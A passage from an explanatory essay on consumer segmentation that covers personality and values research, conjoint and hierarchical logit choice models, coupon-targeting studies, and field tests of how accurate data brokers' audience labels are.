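| Drink coffee | 600 | 300 |
| Use brand A | 300 | 150 |
| Use brand B | 200 | 100 |
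| Use brand C | 100 | 50 |

Sociable people are twice as likely to use brand A, but they are also twice as likely to use B and C, so the result for A doesn't show that its coffee has a sociable image. Half of the coffee drinkers in each group use brand A, so sociability doesn't help predict which brand a coffee drinker uses. The maker of A can still gain by advertising to sociable people, with a lift of 1.33, because more of them drink coffee. Its two rivals would get the same lift.

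Many marketers hoped a portrait of the customer would do more than that. The typical customer of brand A is also the typical customer of brand B, so a campaign designed around that customer's personality could suit either. The marketing scholar Byron Sharp went further in 2010, arguing that vanilla and strawberry ice cream don't attract different kinds of people, and that the same buyers sometimes choose vanilla and very occasionally strawberry. *Using clustering of rankings to explain brand preferences* (Müllensiefen, Hennig and Howells, 2017) quotes his conclusion before testing it.

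Fennell and colleagues' finding concerns general descriptions of people, so attitudes to the product itself may still predict purchases. For example, someone who sleeps badly and blames caffeine may well prefer a brand of decaffeinated coffee. The finding probably holds best for rival brands with similar products and prices, since income surely helps to distinguish buyers of cheap cars from buyers of luxury ones.

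### Adding psychology to demographics

General descriptions of people predict, at least weakly, what types of product they use, but a company usually knows its customers' ages and incomes already. *Predicting Consumer Behavior and Media Preferences*, by Sandy, Gosling and Durant (2013), is the largest comparison of the two kinds of information, with more than 45,000 participants. Each outcome came from a specific statement about a person's media use, social and political views or product choices. According to Müllensiefen and colleagues, most of the models explained less than 10% of the variation even when they combined demographics and personality, which contributed about equally. Sandy and her colleagues recommended using both.

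They found that demographics were the better predictor for electronics and psychology the better predictor for television programmes. This seems reasonable, because income limits who can buy an expensive gadget, while almost anybody can watch almost any programme, so taste can matter more. Personality predicts entertainment preferences even after accounting for demographics.

In Novak and MacEvoy's earlier comparison, the median R² was lower still: 0.04 for demographics, 0.026 for VALS and 0.011 for the List of Values. The VALS figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16, well within the range Wells had reported 15 years before.

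Lin (2002), in *Segmenting customer brand preference*, found that combinations of demographic variables separated customers by brand preference about as well as psychographics did. Neither is necessarily redundant, because the two may pick out different customers. If they do, a company should use both. Otherwise, it should use whichever is cheaper, which is nearly always demographics. A researcher has to put both in the same model to find out whether they overlap.

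Controlling for demographics such as age can change the apparent effect of a value in either direction. An effect may disappear because the value was only standing in for age, as hedonism might with concert tickets. An effect may also emerge. Schwartz found a correlation of −0.35 between age and hedonism in Italy. Suppose that hedonism makes people watch more comedy (an effect of 0.14, on the scale of correlations) and that getting older makes them watch more of everything (an effect of 0.40). The simple correlation between hedonism and watching comedy is then 0.14 + (0.40 × −0.35), which is zero. In this example, pleasure-seekers watch more comedy than other people of their age, but they also tend to be younger, and the two effects cancel out. With real data on television viewing, some effects of values disappear and others emerge once age, gender, income and education are in the model.

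Sandy and her colleagues suspected that their results were weak because each outcome was so narrow, and suggested combining several choices and looking at brands. Müllensiefen and colleagues did both. They asked 343 young Londoners to rank five brands in each of five categories (smartphones, chocolate snacks, clothes shops, coffee shops and television shows). They grouped people with similar rankings, trying every number of groups from two to ten. Then they tested whether adding the Big Five traits to six demographic facts improved predictions of a person's group.

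In London, the traits improved predictions however many groups people were divided into, most clearly when there were more groups. Openness helped most consistently. At best, a model using both traits and demographics placed about 70% of people in the right group. Putting everybody in the largest group also gets many people right, and the model improved on this simple rule by between 8%, with two groups, and 18%, with six.

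The result did not hold for 355 members of a more varied Scottish panel, who ranked the same brands. In this panel, the traits helped only when the researchers made two groups, and the combined model hardly beat the simple rule. The researchers had picked brands popular with people in their twenties, and they suggest that Scots outside that market may have ranked many of them more or less at random, though they call this explanation somewhat speculative. Sharp's claim that personal characteristics have nothing to do with brands looks too strong given the London sample, but a marketer couldn't safely assume a link found in one city would hold elsewhere. The rankings also measured stated preferences rather than actual purchases.

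The same rankings cast doubt on the idea of a general lifestyle. If people had a consistent style as consumers, two people with similar taste in phones should tend to have similar taste in chocolate and clothes. But how alike two people were in one category was barely related to how alike they were in another, with most correlations between 0 and 0.1. The respondents also did not fall into natural groups, with only weak clustering in the London data and no visible clustering in the Scottish data.

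### What companies got for their money

Yankelovich, who had called for segmentation by values and tastes in 1964, returned to the subject with the consultant David Meer in *Rediscovering Market Segmentation* (2006). They describe a maker and installer of heating and cooling systems that they call HomeAirCo. Its new marketing chief commissioned an expensive study, which divided people into five types by their interests and viewing habits. The advertising agency turned the types into characters, including a Traditionalist who botches a repair while his wife nags him to call HomeAirCo, and a woman doing yoga in a perfectly heated room. The advertisements were entertaining, but every segment contained the same number of HomeAirCo customers, so the company still couldn't tell who was likely to upgrade.

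If the five segments were also about equal in size, each had a lift of only 1, no better than choosing people at random. The company's own experience suggested that its best prospects were people who had bought older homes in affluent neighbourhoods, but the study did not identify them. The company might have found them through property records, without asking about values.

Yankelovich and Meer also cite a 2004 survey of 200 senior executives at large companies. In it, 59% said their company had carried out a major segmentation in the previous two years, but only 14% said they got real value from it. If the 14% refers to all 200 executives, about a quarter of those whose companies had recently done a segmentation were satisfied; if it refers only to that group, about one in seven was. The survey covered segmentation of every kind, so it can't show that psychographics was to blame for the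 low satisfaction. One of its sponsors was Marakon Associates, the strategy consultancy where Meer was a partner, which had some interest in finding that companies segment badly because it sells strategic advice.

Their remedy is to ask only about attitudes and values connected with the product, which agrees with Wells's finding about relevance. They consider actual purchases a better guide than either. A razor company, for example, wanted to know whether a better disposable razor would take sales from its more profitable razors with replaceable blades. Household purchase records showed that very few men switched between the two kinds. A further study then found that young men who were dating cared almost as much about how their skin felt as about how they looked, and would pay more for a smooth shave. These attitudes were connected closely enough with the purchase to predict it, and the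 company could use them, unlike the finding that people who buy ammunition like hunting. The new razor won a lasting share of the market without hurting sales of the older ones.

They argue that how deeply to question buyers depends on how much is at stake for them. For snacks and toiletries, they suggest measuring habits and sensitivity to price. For a car, status and self-image also matter, and they reserve core values for decisions such as where to live or which medical treatment to have. One of their examples is the retirement community that provides nursing care when residents need it, with an entry fee of $125,000 to more than $400,000. They argue that it attracts people who badly want to avoid becoming a burden on their families. Values plausibly matter more in this decision than in choosing a razor, but the evidence comes from published comments by residents and industry experts.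 Plenty of old people who stay at home presumably don't want to be a burden either, so only a comparison with them could show whether the value predicts the choice.

Yankelovich and Meer concede that psychographics works for reinforcing and positioning a brand. They credit the old "Pepsi Generation" campaign with bringing together a wide range of people who identified with youth culture. But they doubt that such campaigns sell much by themselves. Miller Lite's advertisement with mud-wrestling models made an impression on its target audience of young men, but sales did not rise. A campaign telling drinkers that the beer had fewer carbohydrates than Bud Light did raise sales. Psychographics can therefore be useful in advertising even where it predicts purchases poorly. HomeAirCo's Traditionalist could make an entertaining advertisement, even though Traditionalists were no more likely than anyone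 else to be the company's customers.

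## Choice models that estimate each buyer's preferences

The razor company in Yankelovich and Meer's article learned things from purchase records that it could hardly have learned from a lifestyle questionnaire. By then, marketing scientists had spent decades building methods that start from people's choices instead of their general statements about themselves. A choice model is a statistical model that uses the options a person chooses to estimate how much that person cares about each feature. It needs no list of values or theory of personality. The choices can come from a survey about imaginary products or from a supermarket's records of real purchases.

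### Conjoint analysis

The survey version is called conjoint analysis. Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, published an early account of it in 1971. Richard Johnson, who later founded the survey company Sawtooth Software, had worked out a similar technique at a market research firm a few years before.

When people rate the importance of a quiet kettle and a low price, they may call both very important, as Lee and colleagues' respondents did with values. Conjoint analysis instead makes respondents give up one thing to get another.

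Suppose a manufacturer planning a new kettle picks a few features and some levels for each: price ($30, $40 or $50), noise (ordinary or quiet) and capacity (1 litre or 1.7 litres). That makes 12 possible kettles. A researcher shows each respondent two or three of them at a time and asks which one they would buy, often with the option of "none of these". The researcher varies the features independently, so that quiet kettles are sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive. In shops the quiet ones usually cost more, so a shopper who avoids them may mind the price or may not care about noise.

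One respondent might give these answers:

| Kettle A | Kettle B | Her choice | Inference, if she makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 litre, $30 | Quiet, 1 litre, $40 | B | Quietness is worth more than $10 to her |
| Ordinary, 1 litre, $30 | Quiet, 1 litre, $50 | A | Quietness is worth less than $20 to her |
| Quiet, 1 litre, $40 | Ordinary, 1.7 litres, $40 | A | Quietness is worth more to her than the extra capacity |

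After a dozen such questions, the researcher estimates a weight for every feature. The manufacturer can then simulate a market with its planned kettle and its competitors' kettles, predict each respondent's choice, and add up the choices to get market shares. It can also test a price of $45, which no respondent saw.

### The logit formula

Real respondents are less consistent than this. The same woman might choose the ordinary kettle in the first question if she answered it again tomorrow. Choice models therefore split the appeal of an option, its utility, into a predictable part and a random part:

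utility of option j to person i = βᵢ · xⱼ + error

Here xⱼ is the list of the option's features and βᵢ is the list of person i's weights. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. If the errors are independent and follow a particular distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of each choice is given by the logit formula:

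P(i chooses j) = exp(βᵢ · xⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(βᵢ · xₖ)

The sum runs over all the options on offer. Suppose the average buyer has a weight of 3 for quietness and −2 for every $10 of price. A quiet kettle at $40 has a predictable utility of 3 − (2 × 4) = −5, and an ordinary one at $30 has −6. The average buyer chooses the quiet kettle with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Dividing the weight for quietness by the size of the weight for price gives the value of quietness to this buyer, which is 3 ÷ 2 × $10 = $15. AI developers commonly use the two-option version of this formula to train reward models on many people's pooled ratings, which amounts to giving everybody the same β.

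A computer estimates the weights by searching for those that make the observed choices most probable. This works well for a large group but can fail for one person. If a respondent chose the quiet kettle every time, whatever it cost, a weight of 20 for quietness explains her answers better than a weight of 10, and 40 does better still, so there is no best estimate. *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* (Rossi and Allenby, 2003) points out that the same thing happens with shoppers who never buy some of the available brands.

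More data on each person would help but are hard to get. Allenby and Rossi write in *Hierarchical Bayes* that respondents tire after 15 to 20 conjoint questions and that few households make more than 20 recorded purchases in a product category. An analyst who wants separate estimates for each buyer therefore also has to use data from other buyers.

### Latent classes

One way to borrow information from other buyers is to assume that the market consists of a few groups and that everyone in a group has the same preference weights, β. A latent-class model estimates each group's weights and share of the market, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Unlike VALS segments, these segments come from choices between products, so people in different segments want different things from a product such as a kettle.

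Suppose half the market has the weights above, while the other half cares just as much about quietness but has a price weight of −4. Buyers in the first half pick the $40 quiet kettle over the $30 ordinary one 73% of the time, and those in the second half 27%. A respondent who picks the quiet kettle once therefore has a 73% chance of belonging to the first half. If she picks it in three equivalent questions, the chance rises to 95%.

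The model cannot represent a buyer whose preferences differ from those of every group. It will assign a buyer with a price weight of −6 to the −4 group, and more answers from him will only raise the probability it gives that assignment. Rossi and Allenby think it implausible that any population consists of a small number of groups of identical people, and accept latent classes only as an approximation. The evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Some studies that Rossi and Allenby review found that latent classes gave poor estimates for individuals, but a simulation by Andrews, Ansari and Currim found them about as accurate as the main alternative.

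### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

That alternative is the hierarchical model, which gives each person a separate β but assumes that all the βs come from one population distribution, usually a bell curve:

βᵢ ~ Normal(population average, variance between people)

The computer learns the average and the variance from everybody's choices, then uses them to correct the estimate for each person. For a single weight, the correction is a weighted average:

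combined estimate = (own estimate ÷ s² + population average ÷ v²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ v²)

Here s² is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate, which is large when the person has made few choices, and v² is the variance between people.

Suppose the average price weight is −2, the variance between people is 1, and one buyer's own choices give an estimate of −4. If that estimate has a sampling variance of 1, it counts as much as the population average, and the combined estimate is −3. If the buyer answers about four times as many questions and the estimate from those choices is still −4, its sampling variance drops to about 0.25 and the combined estimate is −3.6. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the average.

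The correction changes the predicted chance that this buyer will choose the $40 quiet kettle. If he has the usual weight of 3 for quietness, the chance is 27% with his own estimate of −4, 50% with a combined estimate of −3, and 35% with one of −3.6.

Shrinkage is the same correction that Revelle and Condon's definition of reliability implies for a questionnaire score. With a variance of 1 between people and an error variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5, so the model keeps half of the buyer's distance from the average. With an error variance of 0.25, it keeps 80%. The amount of shrinkage also depends on how much people differ. If the variance between people were 0.25 and the error variance 1, the combined estimate would be −2.4, because an apparent −4 would most likely be noise.

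For a logit model the formula is only approximate, so the software uses simulation. It draws plausible weights for each person given the current guess about the population, then draws a new plausible guess about the population given everyone's weights, and repeats this thousands of times. According to *Hierarchical Bayes Models* (Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch, 2005), the breakthrough that made such calculations practical came in the early 1990s. Sawtooth Software added a hierarchical logit model to its conjoint software, and Johnson concluded that the approach was better than the other methods in use.

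A bell curve has thin tails, so a model that assumes one treats very unusual people as very improbable and pulls its estimates of their preferences strongly towards the middle. If half of all shoppers love a brand and the other half hate it, the model may wrongly estimate that many are lukewarm. This matters commercially because, as Allenby and colleagues explain, companies often look for extremes, such as the customers most likely to switch to a new product. Analysts can reduce the problem by combining several bell curves into one population distribution.

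The population average can also depend on age, income and other demographic facts. The model then starts from the average for people like the buyer and corrects it using the buyer's own choices. Researchers can then measure how much the demographic facts and the choices are each worth.

### Coupons and purchase histories

In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (1996), Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby fitted a hierarchical model to the purchases of a panel of households, then used it to choose the most profitable coupon for each household. They repeated the exercise with different levels of information, which Iyengar, Ansari and Gupta (2003) describe in *Leveraging Information Across Categories*. At the lowest level, the company knows only the demographic make-up of the whole market. The next levels add each household's demographics, then its past brand choices,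 and finally, with a full history, the prices and promotions it faced at each purchase. Another version used only one purchase.

Coupons targeted using a single purchase produced a net revenue gain 1.5 times as large as the gain from sending everyone the same coupon. With even a fairly short purchase history, the gain was 2.5 times as large. Demographics alone were of limited value.

One purchase is worth so much because it is a much more direct clue than income to whether a household needs a coupon. A household that pays full price for a brand while a rival brand is on sale probably doesn't need a coupon for that brand.

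The 1996 figures have a weakness because the same model was used to choose the coupons and to estimate their profit. If the model exaggerated how much households differ, it would lead to too much targeting and also overstate the profit from it. *Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) avoided this by scoring each coupon policy on purchases that were not used to fit the model.

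Smith and colleagues studied 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, that made 95,949 shopping trips over 22 months and bought mayonnaise 3,394 times. They fitted models to the first 15 months of data and used them to choose which households should get a coupon that cut the price of Hellmann's from $4.79 to $3.00. To score a policy on the last seven months, they counted only the visits on which the shop's price happened to match the price the policy would have set for that household. Suppose a household made ten visits and found Hellmann's discounted on two. If the policy would have given it a coupon, only those two visits count, and each counts five times.

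The table shows profit per 100 store visits. The last column is each policy's gain over sending no coupons, divided by the gain from sending everyone a coupon. This makes the results roughly comparable with those from 1996.

| Policy | Information about each household | Profit | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupons | None | $5.50 | 0 |
| Coupons for everyone | None | $6.45 | 1.0 |
| Logit model | 5 demographic facts | $5.74 | 0.3 |
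| Logit model | 15 demographic facts | $5.77 | 0.3 |
| Logit model | 15 demographic facts and a summary of purchases | $7.14 | 1.7 |
| Neural network | 15 demographic facts and a summary of purchases | $7.41 | 2.0 |
| Hierarchical logit model | 5 demographic facts and all purchases | $7.53 | 2.1 |

The 15 facts went beyond age and income to include the number of cats, dogs and televisions in the home. Even so, the best model that used only demographics earned $6.57, barely more than giving everyone a coupon. The standard errors are mostly between 30 and 50 cents, too large to tell which of the best models earned the most, but the advantage of purchase histories is much larger than these errors. This fits the finding by Fennell and colleagues that general descriptions of people don't predict which brand they prefer.

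The hierarchical model's relative gain of 2.1 is close to the 1996 figure of 2.5, although the product and scoring method differed. Both figures may be too high, because neither study accounts for stockpiling. A family that buys three jars at $3.00 may be buying two of them early to avoid paying $4.79 next month.

Smith and colleagues also found that the models that predicted purchases best were not the most profitable. Across all the models, profit had a correlation of −0.08 with the average probability that a model gave to what shoppers actually did. Households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of their trips, so a model can score well by nearly always predicting no purchase. The model with the best predictions by this measure, a random forest that used five demographic facts, earned $5.24, less than sending no coupons. A seller needs to know who will buy because of a coupon, which even an accurate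 forecast of who will buy doesn't show.

Knowing how a household buys one product is less useful for predicting how it buys another. Iyengar and colleagues looked at breakfast foods and table syrup, which people often eat together. Households' price sensitivities in the two categories had a correlation of only 0.21, and adding purchases from one category hardly improved predictions for the other. Earlier research had found stronger links in price sensitivity across products, so the strength of the link may depend on the products. In the study by Müllensiefen and colleagues, Londoners' tastes in phones and chocolate were also barely related.

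The predicted gains also depend on competitors doing nothing. *Competitive Coupon Targeting* finds a prisoner's dilemma when rival companies can each aim coupons at people who switch brands. Each company gains by targeting, whether or not the other does, but both would earn more if neither did. When both target, some of the benefit goes to the switchers. A well-targeted coupon policy leaves out loyal customers, who would have bought anyway.

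### Survey choices and real purchases

Companies most need conjoint analysis for products that nobody has sold yet, because there are no purchase records to study. But a respondent who picks the $50 kettle in a survey doesn't have to pay for it. She also sees every feature listed, whereas in a shop she might never learn which kettle is quiet.

Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty tested the effect of real consequences in a Chinese restaurant in 2005. Some diners answered ordinary hypothetical questions about dinner specials. Others knew that they might have to eat, and pay for, one of the dinners they chose. The second group's answers better predicted which dinner they then picked from a new menu. A second experiment with snacks gave the same result. This suggests that conjoint answers contain information about real choices, but hypothetical questions lose part of it. Because people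 know what they like to eat, the experiments are weaker evidence about cars or insurance, which people buy rarely and after much more thought.

Researchers sometimes try to correct conjoint results with market data. Rossi and Allenby warn that analysts can't pool the two kinds of data without first having an account of how people make purchases and how they answer surveys.

### Taste, habit and circumstance

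Someone who buys the same brand every week may like it best or may be buying it out of habit. Suppose shoppers choose between brands A and B each week, and 82% of purchases repeat the brand of the week before. This could happen if half the shoppers prefer A, half prefer B, and all of them buy their preferred brand 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). It could also happen if nobody has a preference and everybody repeats the last purchase 82% of the time.

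Three weeks of purchases can distinguish these explanations, but two can't. If taste explains everything, half of the shoppers who bought A and then B prefer A but strayed for a week, and the other half prefer B and were returning to it, so about 50% will buy B in the third week. If habit explains everything, 82% will. The difference matters to a company because a coupon can win a customer for months if it breaks a habit, but wins only one sale if it overcomes a taste.

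Real shoppers probably have both tastes and habits. In a ketchup study that Rossi and Allenby cite, Allenby and Peter Lenk found large differences between households and a link between one purchase and the next. Tastes and habits are hard to separate when purchase records are short, and Rossi and Allenby concede that some of the taste differences reported in marketing studies may come from models that oversimplify how people choose.

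Circumstances also limit what people can choose. A shopper can't buy a brand that has run out, and won't buy one she has never noticed. A family that has already stocked up will ignore a discount however much it cares about price. A strongly negative price weight may only mean that a person has little money, and the same person might gladly pay for a quiet kettle if they had more. Preferences can change with the occasion, as when someone buys better coffee for guests. Many purchase records belong to a household, so the estimated preferences may blend those of two people who want different things.

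Managers' pricing decisions can add a further distortion. If a shop cuts the price of ice cream whenever it expects hot weather, its records will make customers look more sensitive to price than they are. A researcher can avoid this by setting prices at random for a while, as a conjoint survey does with imaginary products.

### Goals and errors

Even perfect records of buyers' choices would leave the strength of their tastes uncertain. Suppose a logit model estimates one buyer's weights as 3 for quietness and −2 for price, and another's as 6 and −4. The second buyer may care twice as much about both, or may care equally but choose more carefully, with random errors half as large. Analysts can't distinguish these cases with a logit model, because choices depend only on the size of the weights relative to the errors. They usually deal with this by assuming that the errors are the same size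 for everybody.

The ratio between weights doesn't have this problem. Quietness is worth $15 to both buyers, so analysts can compare people more safely in dollars than in raw weights. But a dollar may matter much more to one person than another, so equal dollar amounts don't show that two people care equally.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. They describe an agent by its goals and its planner, the process that turns those goals into actions. People plan imperfectly, so anyone who wants to learn their goals has to infer both the goals and the planner from their behaviour.

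Suppose a man always buys the quiet kettle, whatever it costs. He may want quiet and choose well, he may hate quiet and reliably choose the opposite of what he wants, or he may have no preference and follow a fixed rule to buy quiet kettles. All three explanations predict the same purchase in every shop and at every price, so further observation cannot tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A true account of a person has to specify both complicated goals and the particular ways the person falls short of them. An account in which people always do exactly what they want needs no separate description of their mistakes, so it can be just as simple or simpler. The same is true of an account in which people want the exact opposite of what they do.

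Choice models avoid this only by making assumptions. The logit formula assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they like it, which rules out someone who always does the opposite of what they want. It also assumes that errors are random and unrelated to a product's features. If shoppers regularly mistake $49.99 for something much cheaper than $50, the model's estimates will show a strong preference for prices that end in 99 cents. This hardly affects a shop setting prices, since the prediction is right either way, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give people what they would choose if they saw the facts clearly.

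Other data can help. Returns and complaints show that some purchases were mistakes. A researcher can also tell half the shoppers a fact people often overlook, such as a kettle's running costs, and see whether they choose differently from the rest. But the researcher has to assume that the better-informed choice is closer to what people really want, and that customers who complain mean it. These assumptions are reasonable, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, nobody can derive them from behaviour alone.

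### From a taste to a value

A weight for quietness is also very different from a value in Schwartz's sense, a goal that guides a person across many situations. One buyer wants a quiet kettle so she doesn't wake her children when she makes tea at five in the morning. Another gets migraines, and a third likes things that feel expensive. All three could have the same weights and get the same coupon. If the manufacturer brings out a kettle that is quiet but looks cheap, the third buyer may well be the only one to lose interest.

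Researchers can also apply choice models to values directly. Lee and colleagues did this with their short lists of values, using best-worst scaling, a method related to conjoint analysis. But choosing "protecting the environment" over "being successful" in a survey requires no sacrifice, so a researcher would still need to check whether people who make that choice act on it when it means turning down a better-paid job.

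## Audience segments sold by data brokers

A shop can study its own customers' purchases, but it has no such records for other people. To reach them online, it can buy an audience segment from a data broker, a company that gathers information about people from many sources and resells it. An audience segment is a list of devices or accounts that supposedly share a trait, such as "male 25–54" or "interested in travel".

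### How a broker makes and sells a label

Online, brokers have relied mainly on cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that a company can recognise the browser later. A broker whose cookies work on many websites can follow a browser from one site to the next without knowing who is using it. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) note in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* that 90% of the 500 most popular websites sent information about their visitors to at least one outside company in 2016.

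The broker then guesses traits from the sites. Visits to make-up sites suggest a woman, and visits to retirement sites suggest an older person. Suppose half of all browsers belong to men, and 30% of men's browsers but only 10% of women's visit car-repair sites in a given month. A browser that visits one then has a 75% chance of belonging to a man. Visits to other sites raise or lower that probability, and the broker labels the browser "male" once it is high enough. Some brokers use rules of thumb and others use machine learning, but they keep the details secret.

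An advertiser picks a label from a catalogue that combines the offers of many brokers. Software called a demand-side platform then buys ad space when a browser with that label opens a suitable page. The data cost an average of $1.33 per thousand ads in the prices that Neumann and colleagues collected, and the advertiser pays whether or not the label is right. The advertiser can't see the browsing records behind the label, and a 60-year-old man who sees an ad meant for younger men has no reason to report the error.

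### The 2019 field tests

Neumann and colleagues first tested the whole service an advertiser would buy. In early 2016 they asked six buying platforms to show a charity's ads to Australian men aged 25 to 54, and the research company Nielsen checked who saw them. On average 59% of the ads reached such men, ranging from 40% for the worst platform to 72% for the best. Men of that age made up 26.5% of internet users, so the average lift over random targeting was 2.2.

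The platforms chose the websites as well as the labels, so some of this success may come from placing ads on sites that men read. Nielsen also sells its age and gender data to advertisers. If a platform bought this data, the test partly compared it with itself.

In late 2016, the researchers next tested the brokers' labels without the platforms, comparing them with what members of a paid survey panel had said about themselves. Only 24.4% of the browsers that brokers labelled as belonging to men aged 25 to 54 actually belonged to such men, slightly worse than random selection. The label "male" was right 42.3% of the time on average across 14 brokers, whose accuracy ranged from 25.7% to 62.7%.

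These two results are odd, because even random labels should match the base rate. Either the brokers' evidence was misleading, or the base rates, which the researchers took from the general population of internet users, were wrong for this panel. If men owned only 40% of the panel's browsers, the gender labels had a lift of just over 1. In most cases the researchers could also test the combined label only up to age 44. Men aged 25 to 44 are about 18% of internet users, and against that base rate, 24.4% is a lift of about 1.4. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the labels were poor than that they were worse than chance.

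Shared devices explain some of the errors. Gender labels were right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. If a father reads about football on the family laptop and the mother later uses it to answer the panel's surveys, the broker may label the browser "male" while the panel records a woman. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, since the labels were barely more accurate than chance even in households without children.

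The third test covered interests, and here the brokers seem to do very well. The table shows all the average results.

| Label | Hit rate | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 25–54, with a buying platform | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
| Men 25–54, label alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Male | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
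| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The sport label is right nearly nine times in ten, but random selection would be right 67% of the time, so even a perfect label would be only 1.49 times as accurate (a lift of 1.49). The label for ages 35 to 44 is wrong about two thirds of the time, yet it improves more on random selection than the sport label does.

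Even a lift of 1.3 may be too high. Neumann and colleagues counted people as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, for business or leisure, or to read about it. Their base rate was the 56% of Australians who own a passport, but surely more than 56% would like to take a trip. They chose low base rates on purpose and call them conservative, although a lower base rate raises the lift. If 73% of the panel met the definition, the travel label was no better than chance.

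### What the labels cost

Targeting pays only if the lift is greater than the increase in cost. Using average industry prices, Neumann and colleagues estimated that a thousand ordinary display ads cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it, including the data, the software and the people who run it. For video ads, the figures were $11.98 and $18.90. Dividing these costs by the hit rates gives the cost of a thousand ads that reach the right people.

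| Target | Type of ad | Cost without targeting | Cost with targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 25–54 | Display | $6.30 | $7.12 |
| Men 25–54 | Video | $45.21 | $32.03 |
| People interested in sport | Display | $2.49 | $4.81 |
| People interested in sport | Video | $17.88 | $21.62 |

Targeting men aged 25 to 54 saves money on video ads, where ad space is expensive, but loses money on display ads. The best platform, which had a hit rate of 72%, would have reduced the display cost to $5.83 and made targeting worthwhile there too. Targeting by the sport label loses money on both types of ad. These comparisons assume that an ad is wasted on anyone outside the target group, which is a more reasonable assumption for razors than for holidays.

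### IT buyers and business readers

An advertiser needs a label more when the people it wants are rare. *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) tested segments of people who help choose their employer's computer equipment and software. It also fixed the problem with the base rate by surveying random visitors to the same group of American websites and apps. Visitors answered questions about their jobs to unlock an article or some other benefit. The respondents were 1,249 people whom five brokers had labelled as IT decision-makers and 600 random visitors.

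| How the researchers selected people | Share with some say in IT purchases | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.0% | 1 |
| Labels inferred from online behaviour (three brokers) | 10.4% | 0.65 |
| Lists of named professionals (two brokers) | 18.0% | 1.13 |
| Men aged 45–64, by their own account | 23.4% | 1.46 |
| People who said they read about technology | 28.2% | 1.76 |
| People who said they read about business | 41.8% | 2.61 |

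The difference between the named lists and random selection could easily be due to chance. This is surprising, because a list that gives someone's name, employer and job title doesn't have to guess who they are from their browsing. The researchers looked up 1,354 of the listed people and could confirm the job title for only about one in six.

The names on a list also have to be linked to browsers, which companies called onboarders usually do through an email address or phone number. To test onboarders, the researchers uploaded 100,000 profiles from the lists, then uploaded them again with the postal addresses and phone numbers removed and five digits added to the name in each email address. Almost none of the altered profiles should have matched, and Google and Facebook matched less than 1% of them. But one onboarder matched 75.2% of the original profiles and 74.0% of the altered ones, presumably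 by accepting anyone with the same name.

The last three rows of the table use first-party data, which a publisher collects from its own visitors. The publisher can recognise a returning browser, so it doesn't need an onboarder to link anything. The evidence for the reading groups is limited, because they contained only 103 people in total and the publishers weren't selling such segments at the time. Neumann and colleagues treat these groups as a form of contextual targeting, in which an advertiser chooses the subject of the page instead of the person. But they selected people by self-reported reading, so an ad placed beside a business article might do better or worse than these groups did.

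They estimate that, counting only the price of the data, data on reading interests give more than nine times as much reach for the money as the inferred labels. Adding ad space at $1.36 per thousand ads, the publisher's price for display ads in the 2019 study, reduces the advantage to between five and six times. At that price, an advertiser who bought no data would reach IT buyers for about a quarter of what the inferred labels cost.

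### Who gets an accurate profile

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests with 15 brokers, which found that a profile's accuracy depended mainly on who was being profiled. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile at all, and more likely to have an accurate one. Differences between brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, which suggests that advertisers would gain little by looking for the broker with the best methods. The gap between individual brokers could still be large. In 2019, the best broker's gender labels were right more than twice as often as the worst broker's.

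Both results can be true, because brokers cover different people. Suppose two brokers use the same method, which is right for 60% of affluent people and 40% of poor people. If four fifths of one broker's profiles are of affluent people, it will be right 56% of the time. If only one fifth of the other's are, it will be right 44% of the time. An advertiser who compared the two would think the first had a better method. In an account of a seminar by Catherine Tucker, who co-wrote all three studies, Klein reports that her team found no link between the price of the data and its accuracy.

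The 2024 study links accuracy to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, adds that poorer people's records are harder to combine. Brokers combine records by matching names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The poorest American households move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing, and phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year. Wealth, education and home ownership predicted errors in background facts better than errors in interests. Tucker takes this as a sign that failed matching causes more errors than a lack of browsing data, which should mostly affect guesses about interests.

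Hit rates also leave out anyone the broker has no label for. According to Tucker, 12 of the 14 brokers in the 2019 tests had a gender label for fewer than 2,500 of about 35,000 panel members.

Offline records have these gaps too. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, sent the broker Experian the names and addresses of 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina and bought their ages. Experian's age was within a year of the true one for 64% of white voters and 51% of Hispanic voters. Within each racial or ethnic group, voters in poorer areas were less likely to appear in Experian's data. People who have recently moved or have never registered to vote are probably even harder to find, so the full gap may be wider.

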